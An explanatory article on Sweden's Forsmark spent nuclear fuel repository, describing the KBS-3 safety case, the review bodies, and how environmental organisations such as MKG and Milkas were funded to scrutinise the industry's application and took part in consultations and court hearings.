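# Paying critics and appointing an independent council to review nuclear waste safety in Sweden

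## The Swedish repository and the bodies that review it

Sweden plans to bury its spent nuclear fuel about 500 metres deep in the bedrock at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm. The companies that own the reactors must design the repository, pay for it and show that it will be safe. A regulator, an environmental court and the host municipality examine the plans before the government decides. A council of scientists also advised the government on nuclear waste from 1985 to 2022, and from 2005 to 2023 environmental organisations received public money to review the industry's plans.

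### Spent fuel and the KBS-3 method

Fresh reactor fuel consists of ceramic uranium pellets stacked in long metal tubes. After a few years in a reactor, it has lost much of its fissile uranium and contains fission products and heavier elements such as plutonium. Operators then remove it as spent fuel. It gives off heat for decades, and when fresh from the reactor it emits enough radiation to kill an unshielded person beside it within minutes. The most intense radiation dies away over some centuries, but the long-lived substances take roughly 100,000 years to decay until the fuel is no more radiotoxic than the uranium ore it came from. This is why that figure recurs throughout the Swedish debate.

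Sweden's twelve power reactors started up between 1972 and 1985, and six had closed by the end of 2020, according to a self-assessment that the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM, 2023) published before an international peer review. Their spent fuel goes to Clab, a central interim store that has operated since 1985 near the Oskarshamn nuclear plant. Swedish law does not forbid reprocessing, but since the 1980s the country has in practice treated spent fuel as waste.

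The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which the reactor companies own, developed the disposal method, KBS-3. The method puts three barriers between the fuel and people. The first is a canister with a cast-iron insert that bears the pressure at depth and a copper shell, about five centimetres thick, that keeps water out. The second is bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, packed around each canister in a hole in a tunnel floor. The clay slows water so much that corrosive substances can reach the copper only by diffusion, and it cushions the canister against small shifts in the rock. The third is the crystalline rock, which keeps conditions stable and the fuel far from people. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should hold back most of what escapes.

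The barriers depend on one another. If groundwater washed away the clay around a canister, for instance, corrosive substances would reach the copper much faster. The barriers are meant to work without maintenance after the repository closes. According to a British government news story, *Swedish Government approves plans for underground repository for spent nuclear fuel* (2022), the repository is expected to be finished some time in the 2080s, with around 60 kilometres of tunnels and room for more than 6,000 canisters.

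### What a safety case must show

A safety case is the documented argument and evidence that a facility will be safe, prepared by the party seeking permission for it. For a bridge or an aircraft, part of that evidence comes from tests under realistic conditions. SKB cannot test a repository for 100,000 years, so it has to argue from shorter experiments, natural analogues and models.

The company describes the state of the repository at closure and works out what heat, groundwater, chemistry, earthquakes and future ice ages could do to it. It then estimates how many canisters would fail and when, traces the released substances to the surface, and calculates the dose to people living there. The regulations under which SSM reviewed the application limit the annual risk of cancer or hereditary damage to one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. At the standard conversion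 of 7.3 per cent risk per sievert, this corresponds to a dose of about 14 microsieverts a year, on the order of one per cent of natural background radiation. Under SSM's guidance, the calculations should cover at least about 100,000 years, or one glacial cycle, and at most a million years.

The safety case's arithmetic is easier to check than its inputs, such as the rate at which copper corrodes in oxygen-free water, or the completeness of its list of things that might go wrong. The results also depend far more on these. The version that SKB (2023) published for SSM's current review has separate reports on processes in the fuel and canister, in the clay and in the rock, and others on models, data and the transport of radioactive substances. SKB revised the main report, *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022), again in December 2025, while SSM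 was reviewing it.

### Who applies, who examines and who decides

SKB, the applicant, is owned by Vattenfall (36 per cent), Forsmarks Kraftgrupp (30), OKG (22) and Sydkraft Nuclear Power (12), according to NEI Magazine. The law requires the companies that hold the reactor licences to dispose of the waste, and SKB does this for them. Every three years it must also submit a research, development and demonstration plan, called the research programme (Fud in Swedish). SSM invites municipalities and others to comment on the programme, then sends it with its own opinion to the government, which can attach conditions. The government last approved a continuation of the programme on 18 June 2026 (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar*, 2026).

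SKB needed approval under two laws to build the repository, and the two examinations ran in parallel. Miljödepartementet's *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022), an environment ministry memorandum on funding for municipalities and voluntary associations, describes how the work is divided. Under the Nuclear Activities Act, SSM examines mainly safety and sends the government an opinion and a proposed decision. Under the Environmental Code, the Land and Environment Court in Nacka (the environmental court) examines a broader range of issues, including the choice of site and the effects on land use, the environment and transport, and also gives the government an opinion. If the government then allows the project, the case returns to the court, which issues the permit and sets detailed conditions. The Code also requires the applicant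 to consult the public concerned, including environmental organisations, and a court can dismiss an application if the consultation was deficient.

The host municipality has the strongest position of any outsider. As a rule, the government may allow a nuclear facility under the Environmental Code only if the municipal council has approved it. The council has no veto under the Nuclear Activities Act, but the project needs permission under both laws, so a veto under the Code is enough to stop it.

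SKB learned the value of local consent after its early attempts to find a site met angry protests. Its staff told visiting members of Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management that the industry had not understood at the time that "you can't just turn up with a digger". According to the committee's account, reposted by nuclear-news as *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste facilities* (2026), SKB then asked municipalities across the country whether they wanted to learn what a repository would mean for them, and eight expressed an interest. The search narrowed to Östhammar and Oskarshamn, and in 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar. Oskarshamn is to have the plant that seals the fuel into canisters, and it held a veto over that plant.

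Östhammar municipality held a veto over the repository, but it had reasons to say yes that were unrelated to the safety of the copper and clay barriers. The municipality has 22,400 inhabitants, and two of its largest private employers are the nuclear power plant and SKB, as its mayor noted in a presentation (Sjöberg (2024), in *Östhammar and the Repository*). Its consent still has some value, because it followed the project for decades and would have to live with a failure.

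Two other reviewers had no decision-making power. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (Kärnavfallsrådet, earlier KASAM; "the Council") was a committee of scientists that the government appointed to advise it. It published reports on the state of knowledge and gave its own opinion on SKB's plans.

The two main environmental organisations in the process both date from 2004. Several environmental groups set up MKG, the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review. Milkas, the Swedish Environmental Movement's Nuclear Waste Secretariat, was closer to the anti-nuclear movement. Both commented on the research programmes, joined the consultations and submitted opinions in both examinations. Grants paid for much of this work.

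### Who pays

The money for disposal comes from the Nuclear Waste Fund, which the state manages and the nuclear companies pay into. According to the fund, a company pays a fee in proportion to the nuclear energy it delivers, or a sum in kronor if it no longer delivers any. The government sets the fees each year based on a proposal from the National Debt Office, which manages the state's borrowing. The Debt Office, or in some cases the government, decides what the money may be spent on. Owners must also pledge securities in case the fees and the fund's returns don't cover the remaining costs.

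This follows the principle that the polluter pays. A reactor earns income while it runs, but most of the cost of its waste comes decades later, when the owner may be insolvent or gone. Collecting the fee while the reactor runs spares later taxpayers that cost. In 2022, Miljödepartementet estimated the cost of the whole project at about 150 billion kronor.

By law, the fee covers disposal, decommissioning and research, as well as what the state and the municipalities spend on examining the repository. From 2005 to 2017 it also covered grants to environmental organisations. The applicant's owners therefore financed a good deal of the criticism of their own application, though a state agency decided who received the money.

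### From application to building site

Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan 2026-06-16* (2026), a status report to the municipal council, gives the latest position. Together with SKB's *The review process* and SSM's *A step-wise review*, it yields this sequence:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2011 | SKB applies to SSM and to the environmental court |
| June 2012 | An expert group from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, at the Swedish state's request, reports favourably on long-term safety |
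| Autumn 2017 | The court holds its main hearing |
| January 2018 | SSM endorses the application; the court accepts most of it but wants more documentation on the copper canisters |
| April 2019 | SKB sends the government the additional documentation |
| 27 January 2022 | The government approves the repository under both laws |
| 24 October 2024 | The court issues the environmental permit |
| January 2025 | SKB breaks ground and sends SSM its preliminary safety report |
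| June 2026 | SSM's approval for work in the rock is still outstanding |

Östhammar consented after SKB had submitted the additional documentation and before the government decided. The municipal executive proposed that the council approve the repository at its meeting on 13 October 2020 (Östhammars kommun, *Kallelse och ärendelista*, 2020), and the council agreed.

The government approved the facility in 2022 on the basis of a fairly general description. Under what SSM calls the stepwise review, SKB must then obtain SSM's approval of increasingly detailed safety reports before construction, trial operation and routine operation. Each time, it must show that the assumptions behind the licence still hold. Final closure needs a separate government decision. SKB therefore submits much of the technical evidence after the municipality has decided whether to use its veto.

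SSM can refuse SKB's safety reports or approve them in part, and it has done both. On 20 May 2022 it declined to approve the preliminary safety report for storing more fuel at Clab (SSM, *Prövning av preliminär säkerhetsredovisning för utökad mellanlagring i Clab*, 2022). In November 2024 it accepted the safety report for an extension of SFR, the existing repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark, but required a more detailed design before SKB could build the most demanding of the new rock vaults.

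The municipality reported in June 2026 that SKB had not yet received the first of the three approvals for the spent fuel repository. Work so far has been above ground: felling trees, filling in a water area and preparing space for excavated rock. MKG and others appealed against the environmental permit in November 2024, but SKB had explained when the permit was granted that a court order allowed this work to begin despite any appeal. SKB expects to deposit the first canister about ten years after SSM's approval. Finland is further ahead, as its waste company Posiva received the world's first licence to operate a spent fuel repository in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026).

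### Why the applicant is hard to check

SKB has worked on disposal for more than 40 years, according to its *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*. The site investigations at Forsmark alone lasted five years and produced about 800 scientific reports and 16 kilometres of drill core, from 25 boreholes up to 1,000 metres deep. No reviewer could repeat that work. SSM has its own experts and can demand more evidence, but it too starts largely from SKB's measurements. An outsider needs years with the material to notice what is missing.

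Experience will also come too late to correct a mistake. SKB plans to close the repository around 2100, about 90 years after the application, and even a canister that fails early by the standards of the safety case might last thousands of years. In most industries, accidents, lawsuits and lost customers eventually expose an overconfident engineer. By the time a canister fails, the people who judged the repository safe will be long dead, and the company will probably no longer exist. According to SSM, Swedish law provides for a state authority to take over responsibility after closure. SKB's owners pay for building the repository, so a redesign or a delay costs them money now, while an error that surfaces in the year 5000 would cost them nothing.

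These are reasons to have more than one competent reviewer of the safety case, and reviewers need to be paid for their time. According to Miljödepartementet, Östhammar, the municipality with the veto, declined to comment on SKB's 2019 research programme because the National Debt Office, and then the government on appeal, had refused it money from the fund for the work.

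## Setting the rules for paying critics

Until 2004, only the reactor owners, the state and the municipalities could draw on the Nuclear Waste Fund. An environmental organisation that wanted to study SKB's reports had to find its own money or ask a municipality for a contribution. In 2003 the government appointed an inquiry into special support for such organisations, and parliament changed the law the next year. Payments began in January 2005 as a four-year trial.

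The law itself contains little detail. Section 4, point 9 of the Financing Act allows the fee on reactor owners to cover support to non-profit associations for work on the siting of facilities for handling and disposing of spent fuel. The conditions are in an ordinance (sections 36 to 38 in its current version), which the government can amend without asking parliament. Anyone drafting such rules has to settle who pays, who may apply, how much they get and for what, which agency decides, and when the money stops. Sweden handled the choice of who pays better than the choices of which agency decides and when the money stops.

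### Charging the reactor owners

Regeringen's *Prop. 2003/04:116*, the government bill that introduced the grants, gives two reasons for them. First, SKB had to consult the public before applying, and organisations with money could ask better-founded questions, which would improve the investigation SKB eventually presented. Second, decisions about spent fuel needed broad acceptance, so national organisations had to be able to hire experts they themselves trusted.

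SKB opposed the proposal, and the rest of the nuclear industry agreed with SKB. The company thought the grants could blur the parties' responsibilities and skew their influence on the consultation. It also argued that, under the Environmental Code, an applicant does not have to pay for organisations to take part in consultations or to appeal. It suggested instead giving the municipalities more scope to support local participants.

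The government answered the legal point by arguing that the Code's rule, under which neither side pays the other's costs, applies only to the examination in court. The applicant already pays for the earlier work of consulting the public and writing its environmental impact statement, and the government saw no objection in principle to adding the other participants' costs. It also said it knew of no other case where this could become relevant. Parliament approved the grants on the basis of this distinction, but it covered only the period before the court's examination, and the government later relied on it when it refused to extend the grants.

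*Miljöbedömningar av planer och program*, the report on the bill by parliament's environment and agriculture committee (Miljö- och jordbruksutskottet), records that three members from the centre-right Moderate Party did not accept the answer. They argued that the fee would become a tax if it paid for what amounted to general support for organisations, and they wanted any information gathered with state money to be neutral. The Council on Legislation, which checks bills for legal quality, had no opportunity to comment in 2004, but in 2006 it recommended deleting the provision. According to Miljödepartementet, the council doubted that the grants fitted the purpose of the act and thought that support for associations should normally come from taxes. The government kept the provision, replying that reactor owners have a statutory duty to carry out the research that safe disposal requires, and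 that this includes having the question examined from all sides.

In a proposal to the environment ministry, MKG (2010) argued instead that the money stops being the industry's once it is in the fund, because the government alone regulates how the fee is used. That is right about ownership, but it doesn't settle the complaint, because the owners still pay for the grants in the end. The government's own answer about the owners' duties is better. A company in SKB's position needs someone to look for flaws in its argument, and nobody would much trust a critic that the company had picked itself.

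The grants were supposed to add people with a motive to find fault, so the demand for neutrality is misplaced. Sweden already had a neutral reviewer in the Nuclear Power Inspectorate, SSM's predecessor.

### A thousand members

Under section 37, an association can receive money only if it uses its right to take part in the consultation on a spent fuel facility. Its members must elect the board democratically and be able to attend an annual meeting. That meeting must adopt statutes that explain how the association makes decisions and appoints auditors. Business activity must not be its main source of income. It must also have at least 1,000 members, or be a coalition of associations that together have 1,000 different people as members.

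The list requires neither scientific competence nor a particular opinion, and the government said in 2004 that it would not restrict the associations' purposes. A pro-nuclear association could have applied on the same terms as an anti-nuclear one. The later grants from the state budget were narrower, since only environmental organisations could receive them.

With a membership threshold, officials don't have to judge whose criticism is worth hearing. The threshold also keeps out associations that a few people set up to collect the grant. But the number of members is a poor measure of whether anyone in the organisation can follow an argument about copper corrosion, and the threshold puts local groups at a disadvantage. Sven Gunnar Persson, a Christian Democrat on the parliamentary committee, warned that money would go to central organisations while people living near the site got nothing.

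The bill envisaged requiring an organisation to have 2,000 members to receive a grant, the same number an environmental organisation then needed to appeal under the Environmental Code. The ordinance later required 1,000, while the Code's threshold fell to 100. By 2022, an organisation with 100 members could therefore be large enough to challenge the repository in court but have only a tenth of the members it needed for a grant. Miljödepartementet proposed lowering the grant threshold to 100 as well.

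The coalition rule made up for some of this by letting small groups share one office and one grant. MKG and Milkas both formed in the months between the change in the law and the first payments. In 2008 MKG's members were the national nature conservation society, two regional conservation associations, the youth organisation Fältbiologerna and Oss, a local group in Östhammar that campaigns for safe disposal, according to MKG (2008). The Swedish Anti-nuclear Movement and Friends of the Earth Sweden founded Milkas, and Friends of the Earth Sweden moved to MKG in 2019.

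The large organisations would hardly have done the work without the money. Three of the beneficiaries, Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG, admitted this in a comment to the ministry, *Yttrande från Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner och Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning (MKG) över Miljödepartementets promemoria* (2022). They wrote that nuclear waste had never been a high priority for the big membership organisations and probably never would be. They called what they had built up since 2005 a delicate construction that could quickly disappear without money. They had an interest in saying so, but their account is plausible, because members join to protect forests or the climate and few will ask the board to spend their fees on reviewing bentonite clay.

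### What the ceilings allowed

The ordinance caps both the total and each organisation's share. An organisation could receive at most SEK 2.5 million a year from the fund, and this limit never changed. The total did:

| Period | Source | Yearly ceiling for all organisations together |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | Nuclear Waste Fund | SEK 3 million |
| Later wording of the ordinance | Nuclear Waste Fund | SEK 3.5 million |
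| 2017 | State budget | SEK 2.5 million |
| 2018–2022 | State budget | SEK 3 million |
| 2023 | State budget | SEK 2 million |

These are upper limits, and what an organisation received depended on its application. For 2011, MKG asked for the full SEK 2.5 million and another SEK 960,000 directly from the government, citing rising costs and the growing number of complicated questions in the consultation. In its 2010 proposal, it also called for raising the total to SEK 4 million and abolishing the limit for a single organisation.

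There is a good case for the limit on how much a single organisation could receive, although MKG called it unjustified. The limit left at least half a million of the SEK 3 million total for others, so a second organisation such as Milkas did not need MKG's agreement to get money. If acceptable applications added up to more than the total, the agency had to weigh geographical spread, membership, need and earlier support.

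Inflation was a problem from the start because the ceilings were not indexed. The Council pointed out that the same sum bought less each year and supported indexing it (Kärnavfallsrådet, 2010). The total ceiling rose once, but the limit for each organisation did not change. By 2022 MKG had an office with two employees.

A municipality that hosts or may host a repository can receive up to SEK 10 million a year from the fund. The ceiling for all organisations together is SEK 3.5 million, or 35 per cent of that amount. This is down from 75 per cent in 2004, when the ceilings were SEK 3 million for the organisations and SEK 4 million for a municipality.

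SEK 3.5 million is 0.0023 per cent of the project's cost of about SEK 150 billion. If the organisations had received the maximum allowed from 2005 to 2023, the total would have been roughly SEK 60 million, or 0.04 per cent of the project cost. The fund paid out SEK 4,053 million in 2024, according to Kärnavfallsfonden (2025), so a year's worth of grants equals about seven and a half hours of its spending.

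Most of the SEK 150 billion goes on tunnels, canisters and decades of operation, so comparing the grants with that total cannot show that the critics were good value. But they didn't have to achieve much to be worth the money. If their questions had saved SKB from a mistake costing a thousandth of the project, the saving would have covered all the grants more than twice over. The grants were so small beside the project that it is hard to take their expense seriously as a reason for refusing them, so SKB's objection had to rest on principle.

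### Salaries, but no campaigns

Section 38 lets recipients spend the money on three kinds of work: taking part in the consultations, commenting on the application and its environmental impact statement, and following questions about spent fuel disposal and its effects on health and the environment. The money may cover salaries, premises and other administrative costs. Salaries mattered most, because grants for single events would not have kept a reviewer working on the subject for years.

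The fund paid in advance for each calendar year, which suited organisations without savings. Applications were due by 30 September of the previous year. Organisations had to account for the money afterwards, and the agency could reclaim what they hadn't used or deduct it from the next payment.

Recipients could not spend the money on information aimed directly at the general public, except in connection with the consultation. The government included this ban to avoid financing a campaign, but it was harder to apply than the ordinance suggests. MKG ran an extensive website and a newsletter throughout, and public money paid for practically everything it did, so the agency can't have read the ban very strictly.

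Östhammar set stricter rules for the local associations it supported. It accepted associations with as few as 20 members and let them spend the money on study visits, information meetings and reviews of SKB's research programme (Östhammars kommun, 2018). But the municipality took no position on the repository until its council had voted on the veto, and it required the associations to do the same when they used its money. They could explain open questions to residents but not produce campaign material for or against the repository. A national organisation with a grant from the fund, by contrast, could conclude that the repository was unsafe and argue this before the court.

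Restricting the funding to work on spent fuel caused more trouble in practice. Sweden also has to dispose of short-lived operating waste, demolition waste and long-lived waste from reactor parts, and the same company and regulator handle all of it. MKG had to keep separate accounts for its work on other waste and its international work, and could do little of either because it had hardly any other income.

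### One law, two readings

The Nuclear Power Inspectorate distributed the fund's money to organisations and municipalities until SSM took over in 2008. SSM used the room for interpretation that the act and the ordinance left. In their 2022 comment, Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG acknowledged that a strict reading of the act, which mentions only siting, would have restricted MKG's work considerably.

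In 2018 the National Debt Office took over the fund's payments to municipalities and began to apply the wording strictly. Besides the review of SKB's research programme, it refused to pay for Östhammar's opinions to SSM, its work on preserving information for future generations, and its international activities. The municipality appealed, and the government rejected its appeals in April 2019 and July 2021.

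The refusals followed from how the act describes a municipality's role. A municipality could charge the fund only for deciding whether to use its veto and for informing the public. Östhammar could therefore be paid for reading a report to explain it to residents, but not for sending SSM its written opinion of the report. Once the council had consented to the repository and the government had allowed it, Östhammar could no longer charge for deciding on the veto either.

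Oss lost its funding altogether. It had received money through Östhammar municipality since 2004. It usually applied for SEK 200,000 to 450,000 a year and spent most of what it received on information, including a paid information officer. For 2018, Östhammar asked the fund for SEK 550,000 for all local associations. SSM allowed such grants, reasoning that a municipality may commission others to do what it may do itself. The Debt Office found no legal basis for them, and in July 2021 the government agreed with the Debt Office.

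The government was inconsistent about whether organisations could benefit from this money. When parliament first gave municipalities money for information in the 1990s, the preparatory documents said organisations were not meant to benefit. Small sums were passed on to them anyway, and the government approved the practice in individual decisions and again in the 2004 bill. In 2021 it returned to the original position. The outcome for Oss also shows two drawbacks of SKB's old suggestion that support should go through the municipalities. The arrangement gave a local critic less freedom to argue its case, and it ended when another agency took over the matter.

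The Debt Office read the law as written and the government upheld its decisions, so blaming the agency would be unfair. An agency that spends other people's fees has good reason to be strict. The mistake was to leave narrow wording in place because a friendly administrator made it workable. MKG and its two members proposed that the act state a broad purpose, covering all work on the handling and disposal of nuclear waste, and that any details go in the ordinance, where they are easier to correct.

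### The twelve-month limit

Statskontoret, the government's agency for public management, evaluated the trial and concluded in 2008 that the support had led to active participation and better consultations. It also found that the follow-up did not always show whether the organisations had used the money correctly. It recommended continuing the grants until twelve months after the organisations had been invited to comment on the application to the court, which would give them time to write thorough comments and wind down their activities. It saw no need to support them while they waited for the main hearing.

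The government put a similar limit in the ordinance, of twelve months from the formal announcement of the application. MKG objected in 2010 that this would end the funding midway through the review, which SSM expected to take two or three years. SKB had also closed the consultation without sharing its safety analysis or its documents on the choice of method and site, so organisations would not see the most important material until SKB applied. MKG wanted the limit removed or extended until the government decided on the repository.

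MKG was right, though a late announcement lessened the effect. SKB applied in March 2011, but the announcement came only in January 2016, as Försvarsutskottet's *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* records. The fund's support therefore ended in January 2017, some months before the main hearing. If the announcement had come within a few months of the application, the support would have ended in 2012, five years before the organisations could put their case to the court in person.

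The government considered extending the grants until it had made its own decision, but refused because the industry would then be paying one side's legal costs, which might conflict with the Environmental Code. This was the same distinction as in 2004, but this time it put the organisations at a disadvantage. The government instead set aside SEK 2.5 million from the state budget for 2017 and SEK 3 million a year from 2018.

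The new money covered work on all radioactive waste, so MKG could spend more time on the extension of the repository for short-lived waste. From 2020 it also covered international work. SSM set out the terms for 2021 in *Information om statligt stöd för arbete med använt kärnbränsle* (2020). The terms kept the threshold of 1,000 members and required an authorised auditor to certify that the organisation had used the grant as intended. Comments on other countries' repositories did not qualify for the grant.

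But the organisations now depended on a yearly budget decision. SSM published the terms for 2021 on 22 December 2020, with applications due on 22 January, after the year had begun. The terms for 2023, in *Informationsblad om statligt stöd för arbete med använt kärnbränsle* (2022), came out on 28 December and cut the total to SEK 2 million. It is difficult to keep a specialist with funding decided year by year. The earmarked support ended after 2023.

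### Living on the regulator's money

From 2005 to 2021, MKG got nearly all its income from the fund or the state budget. SSM, the agency that approved its grant applications, was also the regulator reviewing SKB's safety case. An organisation in that position might hesitate to attack the regulator. SSM could, in theory, have punished MKG by cutting its grant or questioning its accounts.

The rules gave critics some protection, since eligibility depended on an organisation's membership and internal democracy, not on its conclusions. But no organisation had a right to a particular sum, because the ordinance let the agency decide how much of the money each one could use and for what.

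The money certainly influenced which subjects MKG worked on. Miljödepartementet states that the association's income steered its work, and MKG's years of neglecting other waste support this. Influence on its conclusions is harder to detect, since a critic who softens a sentence to please a funder leaves no trace of it. MKG and its members praised SSM's flexibility in 2022. Perhaps SSM deserved the praise, but one would also expect it from an organisation that had got on well with its funder for years.

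The obvious remedy is to give the task to an agency with no part in the dispute, though such an agency may be stricter about what it pays for. Miljödepartementet proposed this change for the state grants in 2022, suggesting the Environmental Protection Agency, and the organisations agreed. In Östhammar's experience, the Debt Office, which had no safety review to defend, was a stricter administrator than SSM. SSM had a reason to read the rules generously because it could use well-informed comments on SKB's plans. A separate agency would need a clear instruction to pay for criticism, or it may treat every doubtful item as a cost to avoid.

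The known losses of funding came from the time limit in the ordinance, the Debt Office's reading of the act and the government's budget decisions. The government that had to decide on the repository also decided each year whether its critics could pay salaries. Grants that were fixed for several years and lasted until the final safety decision would have protected MKG against this better than a change of agency.

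## How the funded organisations reviewed the application

In 2008, three organisations shared SEK 3 million from the Nuclear Waste Fund. *Identifying remaining socio-technical challenges at the national level* (Daoud and Elam, 2012), a University of Gothenburg study, reports that MKG received SEK 1,925,000, Milkas SEK 925,000 and SERO, a renewable energy association, SEK 150,000. The pro-nuclear association Miljövänner för kärnkraft received SEK 50,000 in 2005 but nothing afterwards, because it had too few members.

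MKG and Milkas did most of the reviewing at national level. Oss, the local group in Östhammar, belonged to MKG but also worked on its own.

| | MKG | Milkas | Oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Gothenburg, two or three employees | Stockholm | Östhammar |
| People represented in 2011 | About 191,000 | About 4,000 | Counted within MKG |
| Money | Nuclear Waste Fund, then state budget | Nuclear Waste Fund, then state budget | Grants through the municipality |
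| View of KBS-3 | Officially neutral at first, later opposed | Opposed from the start | Critical |
| Main demand | A proper study of deep boreholes | A different method | A real say in the choice of method and site |

Nearly all the people MKG represented were members of Naturskyddsföreningen, the national nature conservation society. Their number gave MKG influence with authorities and journalists, but its few employees had to read the application themselves, along with any scientists they could persuade to help.

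MKG said it advocated no particular method or site and only wanted the environmental court to have the best possible basis for its decision. By 2017 it was asking the court to reject the application, but it still took part in the review, responding to SKB's documents at each stage. Milkas, which was convinced that KBS-3 could never meet the requirements for a final repository, took part in the same stages. Oss worked in a municipality where about 80 per cent of residents supported the project. Its spokesman, Kenneth Gunnarsson, complained that the nuclear companies decided everything from start to finish, and asked why anyone called for public participation if the public's ideas could not influence the process.

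### Four rights that made the money useful

The grants paid for people's time, but how they could use it depended on their rights to see documents, be consulted, speak in court and challenge the decision. These rights correspond roughly to those in the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 UN treaty on public access to environmental information, decision-making and courts, although Sweden's right of access to official documents is much older.

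Anyone in Sweden can ask a public authority for its documents, including e-mails, with exceptions for matters such as commercial and security secrets. MKG could therefore read what SKB had sent to SSM and what SSM's consultants thought of it. MKG published the files of the court, SSM and the ministry on its website, which Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner and MKG described as a national resource. But the law does not cover SKB, a private company, so its laboratory data and unfinished reports stayed private unless it gave them to an authority. In 2011 MKG's director, Johan Swahn, complained that MKG had been unable to get the documents it needed from SKB.

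SKB had to consult environmental organisations, so they could ask questions while the company was still writing its environmental impact statement. However, the law left SKB to run the meetings.

The right to speak in court was broader. Goldstick writes in *Challenges the anti-nuclear movement is facing in Sweden* that anyone could take part in the main hearing without advance notice, and that the court would arrange an interpreter for those who needed one.

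Certain environmental organisations may ask the Supreme Administrative Court to review a government permit that falls under Article 9.2 of the Aarhus Convention. In *Presentation by Kenneth Gunnarsson at the European roundtable*, a talk given in Luxembourg on behalf of MKG, Gunnarsson (2010) called participation "fairly pointless" unless courts recognised the organisations and let them appeal. This was too pessimistic about the earlier stages, because MKG got more out of the right to speak at the main hearing than out of its later legal challenge.

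### From the consultation to the government

The consultation ran from 2002 to 2010. At the public meetings, SKB presented its plans, answered questions and wrote the minutes. From about 2005, environmental organisations could also attend the regular meetings between SKB, the regulators and the municipalities, but only as observers. The organisations therefore did much of their work in writing. The state evaluation of the grants found that MKG and Milkas submitted written comments to almost every public meeting from 2005 to 2007.

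Both were dissatisfied with the replies. Milkas wrote in 2010 that SKB rarely answered its questions and left critical comments out of the minutes. Gunnarsson said that SKB had begun to steer the meetings more firmly, which made them more confrontational and may have put off the public. He proposed that an agency independent of SKB should lead the consultation, while SKB remained responsible for the environmental impact statement. The proposal would have cost little, and it was sensible because an applicant has an interest in how the minutes describe its critics.

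The organisations could regularly comment on what SKB planned to study through its research programmes. SKB could reply to the reviewers, who could answer before the government decided. The government occasionally required more research and a supplementary report.

Even the regulators had trouble changing SKB's plans at this stage. Some critics thought an inland site might be better than a coastal one because of how groundwater moves, and SSM's two predecessors asked SKB to pay more attention to the question. A municipality inland of Oskarshamn was willing to host a site investigation, but Daoud and Elam report that SKB turned it down and investigated only the two coastal sites. Later, when SKB had already spent years investigating the rock at Forsmark, MKG objected to the site because it lies beside the open sea and in a tectonic zone that might become active, and asked for another.

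MKG and Milkas still comment on the research programmes. MKG sent SSM a statement on the 2025 programme, with two appendices. Milkas (2025) dismissed the bentonite as "cat-litter clay" that water could wash away, and rejected water-bearing rock as a barrier. Clay loss is a real concern that SKB has to address in the safety case. But a comment that disputes a particular erosion rate is more useful to SSM than one that dismisses the clay altogether.

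After SKB applied in March 2011, the court and SSM first had to decide whether the application was complete enough to examine. The organisations could point out what was missing. SKB then replied or added documents, and the other parties commented again. These exchanges lasted until January 2016. The slow process suited small reviewers, because they could show that a document lacked an analysis without having the laboratory to do the analysis themselves.

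MKG also cited a finding from a 2010 review for the regulator, SSM, as evidence that SKB was biased and unscientific. Consultants had reviewed the quality of SKB's work at its underground laboratory near Oskarshamn and found that a report on a canister corrosion experiment contained only selected monitoring data. SSM asked SKB to explain this and to plan for greater transparency. But the review covered only limited parts of two experiments and warned against generalising from them, and other quality reviews of SKB had produced no severe criticism. MKG had good grounds for demanding the data, but not for concluding that SKB was biased and unscientific.

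The main hearing took five weeks between 5 September and 27 October 2017, with sessions in Stockholm, Oskarshamn and Östhammar. MKG and Naturskyddsföreningen appeared together, and MKG's *The Environmental Court's main licensing hearing about a final repository* lists their five main points:

- The copper and clay would probably fail, so the court should reject the application.
- There was a large risk that canisters would break down within 1,000 years, which might leave an uninhabitable zone at Forsmark.
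- SSM knew of the problems but wanted to settle them after the government's decision, which was legally questionable.
- Very deep boreholes might be a safer and cheaper alternative.
- The site had rare and protected species, which was reason enough to refuse permission.

SSM told the court that SKB had the potential to meet the requirements and that the remaining questions about the canister could wait for the stepwise review. The organisations replied that the law required SKB to show, before the government approved the repository, that it would be safe. For this argument, they only had to persuade the court that too much was still uncertain; they did not need to prove a corrosion rate.

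In January 2018 the court told the government that it should not allow the repository until SKB had supplied more evidence on the canister. SKB's managing director, Eva Halldén, acknowledged in a company press release that SKB had not fully answered the court's questions. MKG reported the court's decision as a victory for the organisations and for the scientists who doubted the copper canister. A member organisation of Milkas went further in a press release, which the Nuclear Heritage Network republished as *The Swedish environmental movements won!*. But the organisations lost on the alternatives, because the court accepted SKB's environmental impact statement, including its brief treatment of deep boreholes.

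The case then moved to the ministry, which held no comparable hearing. After SKB submitted its additional documentation in 2019, MKG and its members sent the government another statement, and in March 2020 MKG and Naturskyddsföreningen met SSM's director general. In June 2021 they submitted a brief with 25 appendices, according to MKG's *News and events*. They asked the government, if it needed to investigate further, to demand scientifically reported results from one of SKB's long-running copper experiments. Milkas asked how SSM could approve the method at all. SSM had answered that it weighed many parameters together, and Milkas wanted to know which ones. The question was fair, because outsiders cannot check an overall judgement without knowing what went into it. The government approved the repository in January 2022.

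### The demand for deep boreholes

In deep borehole disposal, an operator would drill a hole about five kilometres into the rock, lower the waste into the bottom part and seal the hole above it. KBS-3 depends heavily on copper and clay to keep groundwater away from the fuel, whereas a deep borehole depends mainly on distance from the surface. Groundwater at such depths tends to be so salty, and therefore so dense, that it hardly mixes with the fresh water above, so substances that leaked from the waste would not easily rise.

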